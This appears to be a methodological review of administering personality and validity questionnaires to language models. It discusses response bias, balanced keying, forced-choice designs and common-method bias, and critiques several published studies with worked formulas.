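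A high score on a validity scale does not always disqualify a profile. In *Personality and Psychopathology in Adults with Noonan Syndrome*, a study of a genetic condition, one patient exceeded the cut-off for unusual physical complaints. The researchers kept the profile because the condition causes physical problems and the patient's other validity scores were normal. They could make that judgement because they knew the patient's diagnosis from outside the questionnaire.

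### Giving the MMPI-2 to language models

In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) gave the MMPI-2 to models from the Llama, Mistral, Falcon, Gemma, Phi and Qwen families. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The researchers scored 15 scales for problems such as anxiety, anger and cynicism, as well as the validity scales L, F and K. Each prompt began with a few everyday facts about an invented person and ended by asking whether a given statement was true or false of that person. They presented each statement in a fresh context, at a temperature of zero.

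The researchers then added a strong, weak or opposite description of one psychological trait to these 100 personas and checked whether the score on the matching scale changed as expected. In the larger instruction-tuned Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models, the score moved as expected in 98 to 100% of cases for the strong descriptions and 95 to 97% for the opposite ones.

The researchers also applied the inconsistency scales. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time, so they excluded it based on its TRIN score. For the other models, Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8, similar to the values found in people. Alpha began to decline once VRIN scores passed 60, and the researchers judged results untrustworthy above 80, the traditional cut-off for people. They concluded that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing personality traits in large language models.

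Excluding Falcon was right, and it shows that TRIN can work on a model. TRIN needs only pairs of statements that cannot both be true, and a model that answers "true" to nearly everything will contradict itself on them whatever its character. But the published results still include Falcon's scores, and Vasiliuk and colleagues suggest there that instruction tuning may have amplified its fears and obsessiveness. A habit of answering "true" is a simpler explanation. On the MMPI-2, "true" adds a point on every obsessiveness item, whereas all the L items and all but one of the K items count only when the answer is "false". Falcon scored 60 on obsessiveness, 38 on L and 36 on K, which is about what such a habit would produce.

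The same habit may account for much of the difference between the other models. Across the 25 models with published baseline scores, obsessiveness and K correlate at −0.95. Some negative correlation is normal, because defensive people deny symptoms. But a correlation this strong means the two scales rank the models in almost exactly reverse order, which is what we would expect if the models differed mainly in how readily they answer "true".

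The fall in alpha as VRIN rises is weak evidence of validity, because both statistics depend on whether answers to related items agree. If those answers often disagree, VRIN goes up and alpha goes down, almost as a direct result of how the two are calculated. This would happen whether the items measured anxiety in the model, anxiety in an invented person or nothing.

The persona experiment is better evidence, but only that the scales can measure how well a model plays a role. In the strong description of fearfulness, the speaker is afraid of the dark and of heights. A model that then marks statements about fears as true has understood the description and applied it. To conclude that the scales also measure the model's own personality, one would have to assume that a model without a persona consults some fact about itself, as it consulted the persona description. The experiment doesn't test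 this assumption, and even the baseline scores are those of invented people.

The norms are another difficulty. Because models and people have very different averages, Vasiliuk and colleagues calculated T-scores from a population of 41 language models. These scores show which models are unusual among models, but they can't reveal a fault that most models share. If all the models denied common shortcomings, the average L score would still be 50.

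So the conclusion doesn't follow. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that there is no definitive ground truth for how a language model should answer such a test. It shows only that several old models could apply a persona to MMPI items fairly coherently, and that TRIN flagged one model that gave the same answer to almost every item.

### A screen for confidence ratings

Jon-Paul Cacioli, an independent researcher, kept the clinical tests' principle of checking whether responses are valid before interpreting them, but replaced the test items. His data come from *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026), which gave 20 models 524 questions on six kinds of task. After each answer, the model had to decide whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct.

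These decisions are a kind of self-report, since the model is judging its own answer. *Before You Interpret the Profile*, first published in April 2026, calculates six indices from these decisions and names each after an MMPI scale. In the table, P is the proportion of cases.

| Index | What the MMPI scale of that name detects | Formula for models |
|---|---|---|
| L | Denial of common shortcomings | P(keep, given a wrong answer) |
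| K | Claims of unrealistically good adjustment | P(bet, given a wrong answer) |
| F | Answers rare in the general population | P(withdraw, given an item on which at least 85% of models keep their answer) |
| Fp | Answers rare among psychiatric patients | P(withdraw, given a correct answer) |
| RBS | Exaggerated memory complaints | P(withdraw, given a correct answer) − P(withdraw, given a wrong answer) |
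| TRIN | Saying "true" or "false" regardless of content | The larger of the numbers kept and withdrawn, divided by the total |

The resemblance to the clinical scales is loose, especially for RBS. Suppose a model gets 450 questions right and 50 wrong, and withdraws 45 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. Its L is 30/50 = 0.60, its Fp is 45/450 = 0.10, and its RBS is 0.10 − 0.40 = −0.30. A negative RBS is good because it means the model withdraws a larger share of its wrong answers than of its correct ones.

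The original screen classed a model as invalid if L was at least 0.95, if F or Fp was at least 0.50, or if RBS was above zero. Cacioli tried these rules on eight artificial response policies. The screen rejected a policy that always kept and bet, one that always withdrew and never bet, one that chose at random with equal odds, and two that withdrew mainly correct answers. It passed a policy that judged its own answers perfectly and one whose judgments were noisy but informative. It also passed a policy that kept 80% of its answers at random.

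The study counted that last result as a success, on the grounds that the policy was only mildly biased and that a separate test would expose it. But a policy that ignores whether the answer is correct is no more informative at 80% than at 50%. The screen detected extreme habits, but a moderate habit unrelated to correctness could pass.

Four of the 20 real models were classified as invalid: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 3 1B. The main test was the correlation between keeping an answer and the answer being correct. It averaged 0.18 in the other 16 models and −0.20 in the invalid four. Nearly all of the negative average came from DeepSeek-R1, at −0.80, because the other three averaged almost exactly zero.

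This comparison was less independent than it looked. Since P(withdraw, given a wrong answer) is 1 − L, RBS equals Fp + L − 1. Cacioli acknowledged that L therefore shares algebra with the difference in withdrawal rates, which was one of the outcomes he used L to predict, and he offered the correlation as a non-circular alternative. However, the correlation r can also be written in terms of RBS:

r = −RBS · √[p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))]

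where p is the proportion of answers that are correct and q is the proportion kept. In the example above, p is 0.90 and q is 0.87, so r is about 0.27. Whenever RBS is positive, r must be negative. Three of the four invalid models had a positive RBS, so for them a negative correlation was guaranteed.

### What the correction changed

In November 2026 Cacioli replaced the study with a corrected version, *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026). The original's most dramatic result had come from an error in data processing. On the free-text task, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 questions. The testing software recorded each refusal as "keep and bet", and the grader then marked it wrong, so the model appeared to be confident in dozens of wrong answers it had never given.

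The automatic grader was unreliable for other models too. It marked (1 + √5)/2 wrong where the answer key had "golden ratio", and it marked 2.7141 correct where the key had 2.7183. Of the 168 errors it recorded on this task, Cacioli counted 83 as correct answers in a different notation, and a stricter independent regrade found 73. Cacioli dropped the task from the main analysis, which left 452 two-option questions, and also required a valid model's RBS to be reliably below zero. The random policy that keeps 80% of its answers now passes in 2 to 3% of simulated runs.

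Under the new rules, one model is invalid, four are indeterminate and 15 are valid. DeepSeek-R1 is still invalid, but now because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. It made only six errors on these questions, too few to tell whether its withdrawals track correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, and Qwen 80B Think kept 26 of 27. Both models appear to have blanket confidence, but confirming this takes at least 35 errors, and up to 139 for a model near the threshold. Gemma 3 1B, previously invalid, now passes.

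Cacioli no longer reports the difference in correlation between valid and invalid models, because the new rule uses that correlation to sort models into the two groups. He has also withdrawn the claim, made in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (Cacioli, 2026), that the screen predicts how useful a model's confidence will be in practice. That paper calculated both the screen and its measure of usefulness from the same answers.

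The corrected study is more believable than the original, but it is still one author's derivation study. He set the new rules using the same 20 models he then classified, and nobody has tested the rules on other models. When he repeated the screening using random halves of the questions, only six models received their original verdict at least 90% of the time.

A verdict also applies only to the question format that produced it. The three models that looked worst on the keep-or-withdraw question distinguished their correct answers from their wrong ones fairly well on another test, where they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Across the 20 models, the rank correlation between performance on the two formats was close to zero (−0.07).

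Even within the 0 to 100 format, the result depends on the cut-off for high confidence. With a cut-off of 50, the screen rejected 24 of 33 models because they rated almost every answer above 50. With a cut-off between 90 and 95, 28 or 29 of the 33 passed. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026), an earlier study of seven small models, used a cut-off of 50 and classed all seven as invalid, although their ratings separated right from wrong answers slightly better than chance.

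Cacioli attributes the worst mistakes to treating values supplied by the software as if the model had supplied them. Researchers can make the same mistake in personality studies, as Sühr and colleagues did when they scored non-answers as 3. Before using any validity scale on a model, a researcher should check that the answers came from the model.

### The trained-output objection

*Before You Interpret the Profile* raises the objection that a model's decision to keep or withdraw an answer is the output of a trained policy, not a report of something the model has observed about itself. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the decision is a valid report, and two models that behave differently just have different policies.

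Cacioli accepts that the decisions are trained outputs but replies that the screen only needs them to carry item-level information, meaning that they vary with whether the particular answer is correct. A policy of keeping 99% of answers regardless of correctness doesn't help anyone filter out mistakes, whatever produced it. In the corrected version, Cacioli states that clinical constructs, human norms and explanations in terms of motive do not transfer to models.

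This reply succeeds for confidence ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 92.9% of all the questions correctly, and 96.9% of the half on which it expressed the most confidence. That difference helps users even if the model has no insight into itself.

The reply works because the researcher has an answer key, which the screen uses to sort every response by whether the answer was correct. Most questions about a model's character or feelings have no such key. For example, the researcher has no record of a correct answer to compare with the model's response to "I worry about things." Without the key, L, K, Fp and RBS have no denominators, and the researcher cannot calculate the correlation with correctness. The researcher could still show that the answers vary with the item, but so do those of respondent B in the ten-item example, who is copying a stock description.

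Only two of the six indices remain, TRIN and F. TRIN provides a useful but modest check by detecting a model that nearly always chooses the same option. F compares answers with the majority view of other models instead of an answer key. On a personality inventory, it would penalise a model that accurately described its own unusual character and pass one that repeated what most assistants say about themselves.

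Like questionnaires given to models, the MMPI has no answer key for feelings such as sadness, but psychologists have information from outside the test. They can compare patients who have a documented diagnosis with healthy volunteers asked to fake one, and find the answers that distinguish the two groups. Researchers can easily get faked answers from a model by asking for them. But they would also need models whose accurate self-descriptions are already known, and none exist for worry or sadness.

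Scales that detect overly favorable self-presentation are especially hard to apply to language models. An item on another clinical inventory reads "I've never desired to hurt someone". Psychologists treat agreement as a sign of faking because nearly everyone has felt such a desire. A language model that agrees gets the same score whether it is stating a fact or repeating a flattering claim that its developer trained into it.

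Some self-descriptions can be checked, at least approximately, against a model's behavior. If a model says that it keeps its replies short, a researcher can measure their length. People do not yet agree on what observation would show whether a model's statement about its feelings is true.

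## Preference for one end of the scale or one answer option

Directional response bias is a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. A researcher can sometimes detect it without an answer key by comparing opposing statements. If a model rates both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" at 4, something other than the content of the statements has probably raised at least one of the answers. Falcon-7B, which answered "true" to 96% of the MMPI-2 statements, is an extreme case. In a milder case, a model's answers depend on the statements but are all about a point too high. This barely changes the longest run of identical answers or the spread of the answers, so checks for careless answering that rely on those measures don't detect it.

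### Agreement, high numbers, positions and labels

On the usual five-point scale, a respondent that gives too many 5s may favour agreement (acquiescence), high numbers, or whichever option comes last. Reverse-keyed items separate these biases from the trait, because the trait should push answers to normal and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, while each bias pushes them in the same direction. To separate the biases from one another, the researcher has to change the scale. The table shows the answers of three imaginary respondents that ignore the statement.

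| The respondent favours | Usual scale | Meanings swapped (1 = fits very well) | Usual meanings, listed from 5 down to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| High numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| The last option | 5 | 5 | 1 |

A preference for a label is a preference for a particular symbol, such as the letter A or the digit 4. To isolate it, the researcher has to vary both the answer the label stands for and the label's place in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, did this with 25 questions from a US census survey and 43 models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They first kept the letters in alphabetical order and shuffled the answers among them. An unbiased model would then choose A half the time on a two-option question and a quarter of the time on a four-option question. All the models departed substantially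 from these rates, and models with a few billion parameters or fewer departed the most.

The preference for A remained when the researchers moved A to random places in the list, so it can't be explained only by a preference for the first position, which people also show. The equivalent test for a digit is to change the range of the scale. If the scale is changed to run from 0 to 10, a model that favours the label "4" still picks 4, while one that favours high numbers picks a higher number.

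### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues do not try to distinguish these tendencies. They combine them in a single quantity and ask how large it is compared with the trait. They write the answer of respondent i to item j as

x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a five-point scale), θ is the respondent's level on the trait and b is its directional bias. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, and ε is whatever else affects that particular answer.

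For a forward-keyed item the two midpoints cancel, which leaves θ + b + ε. For a reverse-keyed item the expression becomes 2m − θ + b + ε. Averaging over many items makes ε small, so the mean raw answers, before any flipping, are approximately

F = θ + b (forward-keyed items)

R = 2m − θ + b (reverse-keyed items)

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = m + (F − R)/2

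b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0. The model is close to the middle on neuroticism, but its answers to both sets of items average one point too high.

The model would have scored 4.2 on the forward-keyed items alone, which looks very neurotic, and 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 on the reverse-keyed items alone, which looks fairly calm. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias. Whoever selects the items can therefore set how neurotic the model appears, at least within that range.

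The same two means also show whether respondents differ mainly in trait or in bias. If they differ in trait, those with a high F have a low R, and the correlation between F and R is negative. If they differ in bias, F and R rise and fall together, and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent, with variances σ²_θ and σ²_b, the covariance of F and R is σ²_b − σ²_θ and each has a variance of σ²_b + σ²_θ. The correlation is therefore

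r = (σ²_b − σ²_θ) / (σ²_b + σ²_θ)

and rearranging it gives the share of the variance that is due to bias:

σ²_b / (σ²_b + σ²_θ) = (1 + r)/2

A correlation of −1 means that respondents differ only in trait, 0 means that trait and bias contribute equally to their differences, and +1 means that they differ only in bias. Noise left in the averages moves the correlation towards 0 and the bias share towards one half, so it would make two populations look more alike than they are.

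### Results for 56 models and 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues gave the IPIP-NEO-300 to 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and to ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. They compared the models' answers with archived answers from 20,993 people who had completed the same inventory. Each of the inventory's five scales has 40% to 60% reverse-keyed items, so the averages for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items are each based on at least 24 items.

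On neuroticism, F and R correlated at −0.82 across people and +0.68 across models. By the formula above, bias accounts for 9% of the variance between people and 84% of the variance between models. For the other traits, the shares were 9 to 16% for people and 81 to 90% for models.

Five of the models answered all 300 items with the same number. Four of these were small (8 billion parameters or fewer), and the fifth was TildeOpen-30b. Without these five, the correlations for models fall to between 0.55 and 0.74, which still implies bias shares of about 78 to 87%.

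Larger models were hardly less biased. Among the 46 open-weight models, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits and was not significant for any of them. The proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. F and R still correlated positively across the ten proprietary models, though more weakly than across the open-weight models. Ten models are too few for much confidence in a correlation, and Meyer and colleagues treat this result as descriptive.

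They also compare the models with the average person, on the grounds that averaging removes noise from the human answers. By this standard, even the proprietary models are clearly more biased. But averaging also cancels out people's opposing biases. If one person leans half a point towards agreement and another half a point towards disagreement, their average shows no bias. The average person is therefore less biased than most people, and the median person is a fairer comparison for a single model.

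### How bias raises internal consistency

A bias that differs between respondents can make a scale look reliable. After the scores on reverse-keyed items are flipped, two items with the same keying share both the trait and the bias, so their covariance is the trait variance plus the bias variance (σ²_θ + σ²_b). If their keying is opposite, the covariance is σ²_θ − σ²_b. Bias therefore raises every correlation between items on a scale with only forward-keyed items, while on a balanced scale it raises about half of them and lowers the rest.

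If models differ mainly in bias, an instrument's internal consistency should depend on how many of its items are reverse-keyed. Meyer and colleagues tested this with 29 instruments: the five IPIP-NEO-300 scales and 24 measures of risk preference. The risk measures included questionnaires and choices between gambles. For the gambles, the equivalent of reverse keying is to label the risky option A in some problems and B in others. Across the 29 instruments, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and the average inter-item correlation was −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people.

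On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas of 0.85 to 0.96, which most researchers would consider excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero, and one gambling task had an alpha of −0.52. Alpha is negative when the negative correlations between items outweigh the positive ones. If respondents differ only in bias, this happens to a slight degree on a balanced ten-item scale, because 25 pairs of items have opposite keying and only 20 have the same keying.

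The result partly duplicates the positive correlation between F and R, because both follow from the same equation. But it adds evidence from a different domain, risk preference, and from tasks in which the model makes choices instead of describing itself. The 29 instruments come from far fewer questionnaires (one of them supplies six), so the published confidence interval of −0.98 to −0.90 is probably too narrow. Even with a wider interval, the models' pattern would be far more regular than the human one.

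Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten prompting conditions. They varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its token probabilities, and whether the answer scale ran in the usual direction. In some conditions, the model continued the recorded answers of real people. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 in every condition and was about the same for models above and below the median size. They ran the proprietary models only in the standard condition, so the other conditions cover only open-weight models.

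The correlation cannot distinguish a bias towards agreement from a bias towards high numbers, even in the conditions with a reversed scale. Reversing the scale for every item makes a model that favours high numbers look like one that favours disagreement. Its bias becomes negative instead of positive, but inflates alpha just as much. To tell the two biases apart, a researcher would have to compare the sign of each model's bias before and after the reversal.

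### What a share of variance can show

Meyer and colleagues conclude that the apparent profiles of language models are artefacts of the questionnaire, not properties of the models. The evidence for this is mainly about differences between models, and models can differ little in a trait even if they all have it.

If 56 models had neuroticism averaging 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and biases averaging zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, the bias share would be 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01), or 90%, the same as the highest figure in the study. A balanced inventory could not rank these models reliably, but it would still correctly show that they are all calm. This is a realistic possibility, because developers use similar methods and mostly aim for the same patient, helpful assistant.

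The data give this defence only limited support. If all the models described themselves as calm, their trait estimates would lie well below the midpoint, but Meyer and colleagues found that models clustered near it on every trait. But a model that ignores the items always gets a trait estimate at the midpoint. For example, one that answers 4 to everything has F = R = 4, which gives a trait of 3.0 and a bias of +1.0. A panel with many small, heavily biased models would therefore produce a cluster near the midpoint, which may hide a few models with a clear profile.

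So the question has to be put to each model separately. A model that averages 1.8 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 4.0 on reverse-keyed ones has a trait estimate of 1.9 and a bias of only −0.1. Its description of itself as calm does not depend on the keying, even if 55 other models are hopeless. (Whether it is accurate is another matter.)

The response equation also has no term for how individual models differ on single items. If one model rates itself as anxious about deadlines but not crowds, and another does the opposite, their neuroticism scores may be identical. The equation then treats the difference in their answers as noise, even though it can be real and stable.

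Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for it with a different method. They had ten open-weight models rate over 100,000 English words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or masculine a word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. Each model rated each word five times at a temperature of 1.0. The researchers then split every rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + word + model + (model × word) + residual

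The word term is the effect of a word that is common to all the models, and the model term is each model's directional bias. The model × word term is how a model differs from the others on a given word after its directional bias is removed. The five repetitions allow this last term to be separated from chance.

On average, agreement between models accounted for 32.1% of the variance and the model × word term for 16.9%. The model × word term ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. A model's departures on one scale were also predictable from its departures on the other 13, which explained 1.7 to 3.4 times as much variance as another model's departures did.

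Some of the 16.9% may still come from how models use the scale. The model term accounts for a constant shift in a model's ratings, but not for a habit of using the extremes. A model with that habit would rate high-rated words higher and low-rated words lower than other models do, and the analysis would count this as individuality. The arousal scale, which had the second-largest share at 22.6%, ran from 1 for excited to 9 for calm. A model that sometimes read it in reverse would also have added to the total.

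But it is hard to explain all of the individuality this way. Kriegmair and Wulff share an author with the study of 56 models, so the two results are best read together. Models do differ in how they respond to content, but the words were not statements about the model, and the finding does not imply that a personality inventory can measure those differences.

### Possible causes of the bias

The most obvious possible explanation is post-training that rewards agreeableness towards users, and an early result gave it some support. Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item inventory to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and calculated agree bias, the average of the forward-keyed items minus the average of the flipped reverse-keyed items, or F − (6 − R) = 2b in the notation above. Agree bias was 0.6 for GPT-4 (b = 0.3) and about 1.5 for the other two (b ≈ 0.75), compared with an average near zero in a sample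 of over a million people. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89% of the people, which is not statistically significant.

Sühr and colleagues suggested that human raters may have preferred models that agreed with them, and that training on the raters' judgements then produced the bias. All three models leaned towards agreement, as this explanation predicts. But this is weak evidence, because three models that each leaned one way or the other at random would all lean the same way a quarter of the time.

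Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models and found biases in both directions, with some models leaning towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom. They argue that acquiescence learned from pleasing users doesn't explain this pattern, because it would push all models towards agreement. Social desirability doesn't explain it either, because it should lead a model to agree with flattering statements and disagree with unflattering ones, which changes the model's trait score and not its bias. Noise is also an unlikely cause, since each model's bias was fairly stable across related instruments, though less so between questionnaires and choice tasks.

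These are good reasons to doubt that a single, shared push towards agreement explains the bias, but they are weaker evidence against acquiescence or post-training in general. People also differ in whether they lean towards agreement or disagreement. Developers train their models on different data with different raters, so post-training could easily move one model up the scale and another down. A direct test would compare the same models before and after post-training, but the study included only post-trained models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models with and without post-training and found that the preference for the label A was about as strong in both groups. At least one form of directional bias can therefore arise before post-training. However, this finding concerns letter labels, and the models are several generations old.

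*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on acquiescence. Braun gave GPT-4o and four open-weight models 7,602 two-option questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause was valid, and phrased each question in five ways. The neutral version asked the model to choose between "valid" and "void". The others asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" and an ambiguous version beginning "Don't you agree". A model with an acquiescence bias should accept the first option more often when the question presents it as a statement to agree with.

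In English, the opposite happened with all five models. GPT-4o chose the first option for 2,129 of the 3,394 English questions in the neutral version, but answered "yes" only 1,249 times to the plain question and 1,417 times to the version with "agree". In German and Polish the phrasing also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction.

Braun concludes that, in English, models are biased towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. His counts don't support this for the "disagree" version. He compares the "no" answers there with choices of the second option in the neutral version. But answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, but chose the first option in the neutral version 2,129 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than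 they chose the first option, so all five answered "yes, I disagree" more often than their neutral answers would predict.

A better description of the English results is that models became more likely to reject a statement when asked about it directly, whichever word expressed the rejection. Alternatively, models may have chosen the first option too often in the neutral version, and the other versions corrected this. The second explanation fits Braun's finding that accuracy often improved, though not always. Either way, the experiment provides no evidence of acquiescence. It also used questions with correct answers, and a model may behave differently when describing itself.

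### Balanced keying

The standard remedy is to have as many reverse-keyed items as forward-keyed ones. If p is the share of reverse-keyed items, the ordinary score on a scale is approximately

score = θ + (1 − 2p)·b

For the model with a trait of 3.2 and a bias of +1.0, a scale with only forward-keyed items gives 4.2. The IPIP-NEO-300 neuroticism scale, with 27 reverse-keyed items out of 60, gives 3.3, and a balanced scale gives 3.2. If an inventory is unbalanced, the researcher can get the same result as with a balanced one by calculating F and R separately and using half their difference.

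Reverse-keyed items correct for this bias only if it is equally strong on regular and reverse-keyed items. Reverse-keyed items often contain a negation, which could confuse a model and lead it to give contradictory answers that look like bias. Meyer and colleagues checked this by leaving out the negated items, which changed their correlations by no more than 0.08. Reverse-keyed items also seem to reduce validity slightly in people, and some statements have no natural opposite.

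The larger limitation is that balancing removes the bias from the average without adding any information about the trait. This is why respondent A in the ten-item example, who answered 4 to every item, looked moderate on every trait. A study should therefore report the bias next to the trait score. Shuffling the answer options has the same drawback. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the order bias by averaging each model's answers over all orders, but the models without post-training then chose almost uniformly among the options, even on questions where most people give the same answer.

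### Reversing the scale on half the items

Writing good opposites takes effort, so Meyer and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative that nobody has tested. The researcher would keep all the statements as they are but reverse the answer scale on half of them, so that 5 means "fits very well" on some items and "does not fit at all" on others. A preference for high numbers would then raise the trait score on half the items and lower it by the same amount on the rest. (Reversing the scale on every item does not help, as their ten prompting conditions showed.)

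Whether reversing the answer scale on some items removes the bias depends on which tendency causes it. Reversal would cancel a preference for high numbers, and a preference for a position or a label if the layout is otherwise unchanged. It would not cancel acquiescence, because a respondent that favours agreement would choose 5 on the normal items and 1 on the reversed ones, and both answers would count as high on the trait. Only statements with opposite content can correct for acquiescence. Comparing the two methods on the same models would at least show how much of the bias is acquiescence.

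This method can also hide a real trait. Suppose a model consistently describes itself as sociable and should score 4, but it responds to reversed items as if the scale had not changed. It answers 4 to every item, the researcher converts half of these to 2, and the model's average score is 3. Before relying on this method, a researcher should check that the model follows the reversed scale, for example with simple factual statements.

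### Forced choice between equally desirable statements

A more radical solution is to replace the agreement scale with a forced choice between two statements, where the respondent picks the one that describes it better. It can't agree with both, so acquiescence can't affect its answers. But if one statement is more flattering, a model can still choose it for that reason.

Okada and colleagues therefore paired statements of similar desirability. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate 98 personality statements on a nine-point scale of social desirability. An optimisation program then selected 30 pairs, each with statements about two different traits. The largest difference in desirability within a pair was 0.18 points, and the average was 0.03. Respondents compared the two statements on a seven-point scale, from "left much more accurate" to "right much more accurate".

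The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the matched pairs and ordinary rating scales with the same 60 statements. Each model answered under 50 personas with known trait levels, and was asked to answer honestly in one condition and to make the best possible impression in the other. On the rating scales, the instruction to impress shifted the scores significantly for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With the matched pairs, it did so for only four, although some models still showed shifts too large to ignore.

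The matched pairs recovered the trait levels that the researchers had assigned to the personas somewhat less accurately, though most correlations were still 0.50 or higher. Part of the loss may be due to length, since 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 comparisons. Part probably comes from the matching itself, because a choice between "I am considerate" and "I finish what I begin" can show that a model claims to be more considerate than thorough but gives little information about whether it is high or low on both.

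Simple scoring makes this worse. If each choice gives a point to one trait at the expense of another, every respondent gets the same total, and someone high on every trait gets the same profile as someone low on every trait. Okada and colleagues avoided this with a statistical model that treats each comparison as the difference between two hidden values, one for each statement, and estimates all the trait levels on a common scale. The estimation needs a varied sample of respondents, which fifty personas provide, but a researcher studying a single default assistant has only one respondent.

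In forced-choice questions, a model can also favor the left or right statement because of its position. This is easy to address by showing each pair in both orders and checking that the model prefers the same statement each time.

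## Common-method bias

Researchers often give language models several questionnaires and correlate the scores. They may find that models that describe themselves as more anxious also describe themselves as less satisfied with life. The two traits may really be related, but the scores may also correlate partly because the same model produced both, usually from the same prompt template and on a similar numbered scale. Common-method variance is the variation that scores share because researchers obtained them in the same way or from the same source, and common-method bias is the resulting distortion of correlations.

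### A trait part and a method part

Suppose each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, all independent of one another. The correlation between two scores is then

r = ρ·√(t₁·t₂) + μ·√(m₁·m₂)

where t₁ and t₂ are the shares of each score's variance that come from the trait, and m₁ and m₂ are the shares that come from the method. The true correlation between the traits is ρ, and the correlation between the two method effects is μ. If one effect acts on both scores in the same direction, μ is 1.

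Suppose two unrelated traits are each measured with 40% method variance. The trait part of the correlation is 0 because ρ is 0, and the method part is 1 × √(0.40 × 0.40) = 0.40. The scores therefore correlate at 0.40, which would be highly significant with 100 respondents.

Directional response bias is one possible source of common-method variance, but it affects correlations only to the extent that respondents differ in it. If every model chose numbers exactly one point too high, all of them would have a directional bias, yet the correlations would not change, because a constant adds no variance. Balanced keying removes the bias from the scores.

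Balanced keying does not remove other sources of common-method variance. A respondent that wants to look good will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", and both answers lower its neuroticism score. If it also claims to be thorough and considerate, the same wish to look good has shifted its scores on three traits. *Common Method Bias* (Podsakoff et al., 2023) lists many more sources in people, including mood, a wish to seem consistent, the position of items on the form, and their own beliefs about which traits go together.

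### The dispute over human surveys

Survey researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Podsakoff and colleagues summarise seven analyses of the sources of variance in many published measures. On average, the trait accounted for 41% of the variance and the method for 24%, with the method's share ranging from 18% to 32%.

They also collected 233 correlations from 59 meta-analyses and compared studies in which one person rated both variables with studies in which different people did. Correlations from a single rater were on average 1.6 to 2.5 times as large, depending on whether the variables were desirable or undesirable. Measuring both variables on one occasion instead of two mattered less, with correlations 0.94 to 1.44 times as large.

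The ratios for a single rater may overstate the bias. A colleague often can't tell how committed someone feels to her job, so the colleague's rating reflects her commitment less accurately. This lowers the correlation for a reason unrelated to shared method.

Podsakoff and colleagues cite several sceptics, including the psychologist Paul Spector. Some consider common-method bias exaggerated, and others suspect that it is an urban legend. One argument for this view is that unrelated items should correlate strongly if a shared method inflates everything. In a 2009 study that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, such items correlated at 0.04 when six places apart and 0.09 when adjacent. Their review presents this as an increase of 225%, but the difference is only 0.05.

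Small correlations between items add up when researchers combine the items into scales. If the items within each of two ten-item scales correlate at 0.3, correlations of 0.04 and 0.09 between items from different scales imply correlations of 0.11 and 0.24 between the scales. A correlation of 0.24 is large enough for a researcher to publish and explain.

The formula gives the sceptics better support, because random error pulls correlations towards zero while shared method variance usually pushes them up. With the average shares of 41% and 24%, unrelated traits show a correlation of 0.24, but traits that truly correlate at 0.50 show one of 0.45 (0.50 × 0.41 + 0.24). Under these assumptions, the observed correlation is too high only when the true one is below about 0.41. However, a true correlation of −0.50 would appear as +0.04, so a strong negative relationship could go undetected.

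A shared method may therefore not always inflate correlations, but it seems wrong for researchers to ignore it. Its effect depends on the share of method variance, and the average share for people is weak evidence about the share for models.

### Separating the measurements

The simplest remedy is to measure the two variables at different times, so that moods change and people forget their earlier answers. The delay has to be long enough. Podsakoff and colleagues cite studies in which an hour made no appreciable difference, while three weeks to a month did.

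A fresh context removes a language model's memory of earlier answers and the effects of neighbouring items. A filler task inside one long conversation would not reliably remove those effects, because the earlier answers would still be in the context. But every fresh context uses the same weights, so the learned self-description and response habits remain.

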